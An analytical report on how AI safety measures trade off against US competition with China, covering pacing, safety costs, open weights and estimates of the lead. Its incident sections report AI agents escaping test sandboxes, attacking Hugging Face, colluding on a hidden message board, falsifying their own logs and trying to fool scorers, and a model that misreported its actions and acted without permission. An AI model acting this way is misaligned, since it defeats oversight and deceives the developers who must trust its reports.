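# Competing with China on AI and investing in safety: how the two conflict and how to weigh them

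## The contest between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries build general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Both governments regard these models as a source of economic and military strength, and American officials often describe the relationship as a race. Many of the people who build the most capable systems warn that they could do grave harm if developers hurry. It is hard to act on both views, because a rival can catch up during the months a developer spends making a system safe.

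### Who competes

Much of the competition is among American companies. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta all want to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the institution, described a contest among these laboratories to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any mental work people do. The contest is expensive because developers need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, to train and run models. Chan reported in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), his statement to a committee of the House of Representatives, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers,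 planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years.

Alibaba's best-known Chinese competitors are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The top Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. Chinese developers have less capital, and they are short of compute because American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. According to Chan, they have responded by getting more performance out of fewer chips and by publishing models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. Most leading American models are closed, and customers pay to use them.

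Beijing has issued national plans since 2017 for putting AI into manufacturing, health care and public services, and it is building a chip industry that could do without foreign suppliers. Washington leaves most of the investment to private firms and restricts exports. Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings discussion, pointed out that Washington also uses the race with China to justify producing more energy and regulating AI companies lightly. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, argued there that the race is mostly a way to justify policy after the fact in the United States and a more genuine motive in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry has also promoted the idea to argue for military partnerships and less regulation. An argument can be correct even if it benefits the people who make it, so their motives matter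 less than which race they mean.

### Three races under one name

In the simplest sense, the AI race is a competition to build the most capable model. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and often measure a lead by how many months a follower needs to reach the same scores. The race has no permanent winner because any release can change the order.

People also use "race" to mean a contest over adoption, in which each country tries to spread AI further through its economy and armed forces. In this contest, a slightly weaker model that runs in every factory helps a country more than a stronger one that few people use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the two countries, and separate adoption by national security organisations from adoption in the economy. Chinese policymakers,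 in Chan's phrase, are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI everywhere in the economy, but AGI is not their overriding goal, although some founders of Chinese AI companies do talk about it. China's military and security agencies have also long sought AI for both defence and attack.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think that China may already be years ahead in deployment. They note that China has more industrial robots in use than the rest of the world combined, as well as 18 fully automated port terminals. These figures only weakly support the claim, because they measure automation in general, much of which does not depend on frontier models. They also cite more relevant survey evidence that 72% of people in China say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They conclude that rigorous testing and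 safeguards would speed up Western adoption, since people resist tools they distrust.

The race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, differs from both because it is supposed to have a finish line. The first country or company to cross it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Many analysts doubt this. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls the idea "breakaway dominance" and argues that Chinese developers follow too closely for anyone to break away. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* denies that any single threshold exists and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

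How much a three-month delay matters therefore depends on what the contest is over. If it is over who has the best current model, a delay may lose a developer customers and prestige. If it is over adoption, three months hardly matter, because economies take years to absorb a new technology. If superintelligence is close and its first owner can dominate everyone else, three months could decide the outcome.

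### The dangers and the work against them

Safety work addresses misuse, loss of control and accidents in military use. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in their cyber operations. It also found that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.

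Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. It is possible because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This error was harmless, but the damage a similar one does elsewhere depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it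 has permission to do.

Weapons and command systems rank high on all of those counts. A targeting program could mistake an airliner for a bomber, or warning software could classify an exercise as an attack, when commanders had left no time for a person to check. Neither accident would require a malicious user or a machine with its own aims. An army that rushes AI into service to keep up with an opponent also endangers itself.

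Work to reduce these dangers includes alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. It also includes testing, or evaluation, which looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before a model goes into use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate branch of this work. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

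Automated monitors scan a running model's actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons toward an answer, and alert staff to anything suspicious. Security measures limit what a model can access and protect the model itself from theft. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another.

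A developer can also hold a model back by postponing its release or suspending its training. OpenAI held back Astra, an upcoming model, in August 2026 after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

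### AI that builds its successors

All of this work takes time, and AI companies are now using AI to shorten the time between one generation of models and the next. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, so each advance helps speed up the next. In the full form, an AI system would design and build its successor without human help. No company had reached that point when it published its figures in 2026.

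Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of the company's standard exercises, Claude tries to make a small training program run faster. Its best result rose from about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about fifty-two-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People are still better at choosing which problems are worth working on.

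In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research staff were already using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

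The acceleration leaves safety researchers less time. Anthropic reports that in one year, the longest software tasks its best models could complete grew from about an hour and a half to 12 hours. Researchers who spend a year developing a safety method may then have to apply it to models that can handle tasks eight times as long as the models they started with could. Flaws could also accumulate, since a model with a slight tendency to misbehave might pass on a stronger one to the models it helps build. And if progress compounds, a small lead could become a large one, which makes every developer reluctant to wait while others proceed. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

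Limited compute slows AI progress, and at Anthropic human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. The trend might also flatten, though the company considers that unlikely. Any estimate of how little time is left is a guess.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave access to outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

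On 8 July OpenAI started a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a fault in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for ways to cheat, came across one another and began to use an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the answers, and their written reasoning suggested that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The effort would not have helped them cheat, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

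OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI acknowledges earlier signs in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the board meant. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate somewhat overstates what the monitors could have done at the time, since OpenAI later improved them with the incident in mind, but the basic tool existed before the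 breach.

The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the following days, when, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. People have drawn very different conclusions from the investigation. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. The same article reports that some investors dismiss the talk of slowing down as an attempt by the leading firms to get rules that suit them.

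Whether or not Cotra's forecast was right, OpenAI now had to decide how long to wait while its rivals carried on. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company spoke of significant cost and delay, and expected other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had asked the American government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown.

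Anthropic says that more time would probably be good for the world, but that a slowdown that merely lets the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Some precautions avoid this difficulty. Switching on monitors that a company already owns delays development less than postponing its largest training run, and guarding a model against theft makes it safer while also keeping it from competitors. Which decisions, then, force a choice between speed and caution, and how should companies and governments make that choice?

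## What safety measures cost in speed

A safety tax is the speed, capability or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It is the difference between what the developer achieves with the precaution and what the same staff, chips and budget would have achieved without it. If a company could have reached a given level of capability on 1 March but reaches it on 1 April because it spent the time on tests, the tax is one month. The tax can also be expressed as the gap in capability between the company's best model on 1 March and the one it could have had by then. The same one-month delay leaves a wider gap when models are improving faster, so the gap will grow as AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up.

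Safety measures change the lead between two rivals only if they delay one more than the other. If an American developer spends an extra month on safety, its lead over a Chinese developer shrinks by a month, unless the Chinese developer is delayed by a month too.

### The forms of the tax

OpenAI lost training time when it suspended some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Its safety monitoring also takes up compute. The monitors that it expanded after the Hugging Face incident use roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference they watch (running a model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost of this compute on to customers and has not disclosed how much of its total compute the monitors cover. The monitors' share of OpenAI's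 total compute is therefore not publicly known. If a tenth of the company's compute went to monitored work, the monitors would use another 2% of the total.

Developers spend money on testers, auditors and security staff. They can also forbid tasks that their models are able to do, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6.2 in November with stricter safeguards against hacking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the safeguards might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. That work includes defenders' searches for flaws to repair. A developer loses more when it leaves an ability out of the model, for example by removing material from the training data, because it cannot then restore the ability for trusted customers by changing a setting.

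Developers can trade some resources for others. For example, they can spend money on more chips to shorten a training run. Time spent on safety is harder to recover with money, because some of the work consists of watching how a system behaves and fixing the problems that appear.

### What reporting and testing would cost

Many proposed safety rules would take little time to follow. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models are meant to follow, and would protect whistleblowers. The companies would also have to test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons,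 and tell the government about any that can.

Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research. He guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded the total up to $25 million because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. The combined 2% would reduce an assumed tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

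Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress, so 2% of compute is worth three to six days. A complete two-week stop would be equivalent to losing about 5% to 9% of compute. OpenAI's summer pause was only partial, but it may still have slowed the company more than all the rules on Alexander's list would.

The 1% estimate is the weakest number, because it rests on informal conversations and treats delay as spending. A developer that has to wait three weeks for an auditor's verdict loses three weeks, however little the auditor charges. The rules he considered also include no mandatory waiting period and no power to block a release, so his estimate is little help in judging a law that had either. He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such burdens might accumulate. Ten burdens of 10% each would double the cost of training and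 cut the tenfold advantage to fivefold. He doesn't consider a pause, because most of its advocates want China to join it.

For disclosure and testing, the estimate is still persuasive, because the burden would be small even if the estimate were far off. Alexander worries more about rules for businesses that use AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires any institution that makes decisions with AI to assess possible discrimination every year. Such a duty would burden a school or start-up far more than a company with a billion-dollar training budget, and it would harm adoption, where China hopes to win.

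Outside checks can also find serious faults with little delay. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research in 2026 found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

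### Setbacks and the price of haste

Some precautions take time at first but save it later. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that developing AI at full speed is slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A developer that deliberately ran its research below full speed might avoid such missteps and reach the same point no later than one that did not.

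This is true only under certain conditions. Let d be the time a precaution takes and L the time a setback would cost. Let p₀ be the probability of the setback without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. On average the developer saves time if

d < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a setback would delay a developer by eight weeks, and a safety review lowers the chance of that setback from 50% to 25%. The review then saves two weeks on average. A one-week review would therefore speed the developer up, while a month-long review would slow it down but might still be worth doing for the harm it prevents.

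The Hugging Face incident fits the argument well. Running the monitors OpenAI already had would have taken a modest amount of compute and might have prevented a two-week pause.

September fits less well, because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its test environments and an agent still got out on 20 September. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was supposed to have no internet access. But it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced a second training pause on 25 September. Reuters reported that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

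A similar exercise in August would have taken days and might have caught the gap. So the evidence is stronger for specific security work than for slowing down in general. A developer that trained its models at half the pace on the same faulty network could have had the same escape. Parrack says only that pacing "may" involve little or no loss of speed, and evidence from one company doesn't justify a stronger claim.

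### Holding back a finished model

On 28 September, three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. But it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, as quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

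OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales and prestige. It launched the next version on 17 November, the same day it published the model's safety documentation, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released. The loss is smaller than that delay suggests if GPT-6.2 is the better model, as OpenAI expected its later models to be.

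The company had good commercial reasons to accept the delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the models for professional work, and a business cannot rely on an agent that misreports what it has done. Holding back a model can also keep useful information from competitors. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. But its release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. For a release as flawed as GPT-6.1, safety and competition conflict much less than the headlines suggest.

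A training pause conflicts more directly with competition, because it can delay every later model while rivals continue. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Much of the benefit of OpenAI's pause went to outsiders. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and further escapes would have lengthened the list. The September exercise also revealed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

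The two announced pauses together lasted about three weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold for longer, so three weeks is a lower bound on the disruption. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. That would avoid idle weeks, but nobody could know beforehand how long the delay would be.

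### Limiting AI-run AI research

In their July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of ability appear within a jurisdiction, which could be one country or many. A government might do this by limiting the compute that companies use for research while still letting them sell their existing models.

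According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the letter depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good remedy. If companies are far from automating research, a limit on automation slows them little and does little for safety. Both effects grow as automation gets closer.

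How much safety measures slow AI development also depends on the baseline. TheZvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents do, but want to avoid a further acceleration far beyond that. The slowdown they favor could be close to zero relative to today's rate of progress, but enormous relative to the fastest possible rate, which a developer with a rival has to consider.

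Suppose full automation would make research five times as fast. A country that kept to the present pace for six months would make six months of progress instead of thirty. If its rival automated in the meantime, the rival would catch up by four months of progress every month and erase a six-month lead in six weeks.

But the rival would first need models good enough to do the research and enough chips to run them. For this reason, mtslive asks in *America First* whether the United States could pace alone, since it would need to coordinate with China only if China might otherwise overtake it. Parrack thinks the United States can pace because of its advantage in compute.

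A limit would give safety researchers more time with each generation of models and leave people in charge of more decisions. It would also hold back the acceleration that could decide the competition with China. Carrying out the limit more efficiently would not remove this conflict.

### Publishing open weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. It can't do any of this reliably after publishing them, because users run the model on their own machines and can train it to stop refusing. Publishing the weights also gives competitors the model. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built some of its reasoning models on Llama, which Meta had published. An American company that keeps its best model closed therefore protects both the public and its own lead in capability.

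Keeping the weights of American models closed limits their adoption. Customers who build products on free Chinese models instead may never come back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan that placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier in capability, and much cheaper to run. The bank judged that the United States still led in capability, while China competed on cost, openness and distribution. Closed weights also prevent outside researchers from studying a model's internal workings. They therefore help the United States compete to build the most capable model but hurt it in the competition for worldwide adoption.

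A company that wants to publish a model with a dangerous ability can first try to remove that ability, for instance by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. Suppose this lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 80% to 70%, and its predecessor scored 40%. The new model would still keep three-quarters of its improvement over the predecessor.

In this example the tax is small if the model's other abilities do not suffer, but the gain in safety is also small. A model that scores 70% is still more dangerous than one that scores 40%, and anyone who downloads it can train it further, perhaps on the material the company left out. To bring the score back to 40%, the company would probably have to remove a lot of the model's ordinary programming skill, and the tax would be much higher.

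### Passing a domestic safety law

American politicians of both parties bring up China when they discuss AI law. When Republican Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in May 2025, he argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style regulation. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything else. Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Industry lobbyists cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, claiming that different rules in each state would slow the country down.

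The argument returned in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they create, but also wanted to stay ahead of China. President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot.

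These statements conflate several policies. A moratorium delays development, and Johnson is right that a one-sided one would reduce the lead, but requiring companies to publish a safety policy causes almost no delay. Bessent's position is compatible with a law that makes companies liable for damage. The complaint about differing state rules is an argument for one federal law, which could include safety requirements. Trump's premise counts against his conclusion, since a small delay is less risky for a country with a large lead than for one that is barely ahead.

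Arbel and Tokson reply more generally that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too. They think an American lead is worth having, but that governments should still weigh AI's costs and benefits as they do for medicines and cars. They doubt that self-improving AI would change this, because returns may diminish and because chips and electricity remain scarce. Their argument is weakest against the people who fear China most, because a short delay could matter a great deal if they are wrong about self-improving AI.

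Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency. David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Alexander wrote, fought safety regulation while also working to loosen controls on chip exports. Alexander cites a projection that direct chip sales to China would shrink the American compute advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times, a far larger loss than 2%. This is a weakness in Sacks's position, but it doesn't show that any particular safety law is wise.

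Chinese commentators distrust both American camps. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert whom Qi interviewed for the state-run newspaper Global Times, thinks that American companies are calling for a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up, and that no company will actually slow down. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei combined his appeal for a slowdown with a demand for tighter chip controls. But OpenAI had already paused its training once before the article appeared, and it did so again nine days afterward.

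A law that requires disclosure, testing and whistleblower protection gives the public early warning and delays developers by a few days at most, so it hardly conflicts with competing against China. A law that lets officials delay a model does conflict with it, but the law applies to every American developer, so careful companies don't lose ground to careless domestic rivals.

### Refusing military uses

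In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed over how the military could use Claude. In a public statement in February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic generally supported military and intelligence work, but would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, and said that to the company's knowledge the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), by March the dispute was over whether to ban Claude from government work altogether, though intelligence officials were already using it to interpret data and plan operations.

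When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to build AI into a range of military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His reasoning is strongest for tasks decided in seconds, such as shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting for a person may mean losing a ship. It is weaker for a language model that its maker considers unfit for the job. Arbel and Tokson warn that a race pushes commanders to delegate too much to machines and oversee them too little.

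Anthropic's limits rule out some uses of its models but do not slow the development of its next one. The ban on domestic surveillance protects civil liberties and has little bearing on competition with China. The limit on weapons could put the United States at a disadvantage if China fielded working autonomous weapons, but even then the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. This also makes Anthropic's refusal less effective, since a competitor's model may end up in the same weapon. The sharpest conflict in this dispute was over whether a private company or an elected government decides which uses are allowed, and much of it would remain even if China had no AI industry.

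### When the conflict is direct

Safety and competition conflict directly when a safety measure takes calendar time, rivals do not face the same delay, and everyone shares the benefit. Each of these conditions makes the others worse. A developer can raise capital to cover the money or compute a measure requires, but it cannot recover lost time. If its rivals had to wait as well, the delay would not change anyone's position. And if the developer kept the whole benefit, as a company largely does when it repairs a product that deceives its customers, it would have enough reason to wait even if its rivals did not.

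Escaping agents and loss of control are shared hazards, because one developer's haste endangers every developer. A company that stops to reduce such a hazard bears the whole delay but gets only part of the protection, while companies that keep going share the protection without slowing down. An American law could make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share the delay, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Of the five decisions, a one-sided limit on AI-run research meets all three conditions most fully, and how much it sets back the side that adopts it depends on how far ahead that side was to begin with.

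## The size of the American lead and how much could be spent

A country can lead in AI by having more advanced models, more compute, or wider deployment. Analysts measure a lead in models in months and a lead in compute as a ratio. They have no agreed unit for deployment, so they count robots, downloads or customers. In late 2026, American models were a few months ahead of Chinese ones, American compute was roughly two years ahead, and China led in some areas of deployment.

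### Months of model capability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

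A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figures for other open-weight releases, going back to 2024, range from 71 to 175 days behind at launch.

Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and 4.4 months behind on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes on China for the Hoover Institution, estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. In May, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gave the lead as "at least several months".

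The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Some use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones, but Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, China may be closer than estimates based on open-weight models indicate. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI had models in 2026 that it chose not to release.

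The gap also depends on the skill being measured. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, tested, among other things, whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Three months later, however, 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that a DeepSeek model had come second in a different evaluation of cybersecurity skills.

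The follower's models can become useful for new kinds of work even while the gap in months stays steady. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, not much further behind than Kimi K3. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Based on Mozilla's figures, the gap could even close. The length of task that open models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so if both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is weak because a follower that learns from the leader's models will find it harder to keep up that pace as it gets close.

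### The ratio of compute

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the compute and 18% of the chips, many of which were weaker models. These shares imply an American advantage of seven or eight to one. Wang puts it at seven and Parrack at nine, while Astral Codex Ten put it at ten in 2025. Anthropic cites a study's projection of about eleven if Washington tightens its restrictions.

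A ratio can be converted into time. If compute grows by a factor g each year, an advantage of R to one is worth

ln R / ln g years

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a nine-to-one lead equals 1.8 years of growth. Growth has slowed since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity settles at that rate, the same lead will equal 2.4 years of growth.

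China's models are much closer to the frontier than you would expect from its compute. Chan attributes this to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan thinks distillation alone cannot explain it, because Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. But efficiency only narrows the gap if the leader doesn't adopt the same improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold.

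### Breadth of deployment

The American advantage shrinks or reverses here. Futurism reports that Stanford's AI Index found China deploying industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate, so China's advantage in robots is about as large as the American advantage in compute.

China's models have also passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, according to Chan, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies earn far more from their models, and Chan names Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars. Nobody has a sound way to combine robots, downloads and revenue into one measure, so any claim that one country leads in deployment depends heavily on what its author chose to count.

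### What spending the lead means

To spend a lead is to use months of advantage for safety work while staying ahead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and wants to keep a reserve of M months. If it develops at a fraction r of its rival's speed, its lead shrinks by 1 − r months every month, and it can continue for

(L − M) / (1 − r) months

A country with a six-month lead that keeps two months in reserve could stop development completely for four months or work at half its rival's speed for eight. With a three-month lead it could stop for only one month, and with a nine-month lead for seven. The highest estimate of the lead is three times the lowest but leaves seven times as much time for safety, because the same two months are subtracted from each.

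The formula assumes that the rival keeps its pace. AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and mtslive thinks this is very plausible. If a three-month American pause cut China's speed by a third, China would gain two months instead of three. No one has measured the size of this effect. It would also be delayed if American companies slowed their research but kept releasing models they had already built.

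*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows what spending some of the lead could look like inside a company. Its example laboratory devotes 64% of its compute to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. After a reallocation, capability research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress that might follow once AI automates AI research.

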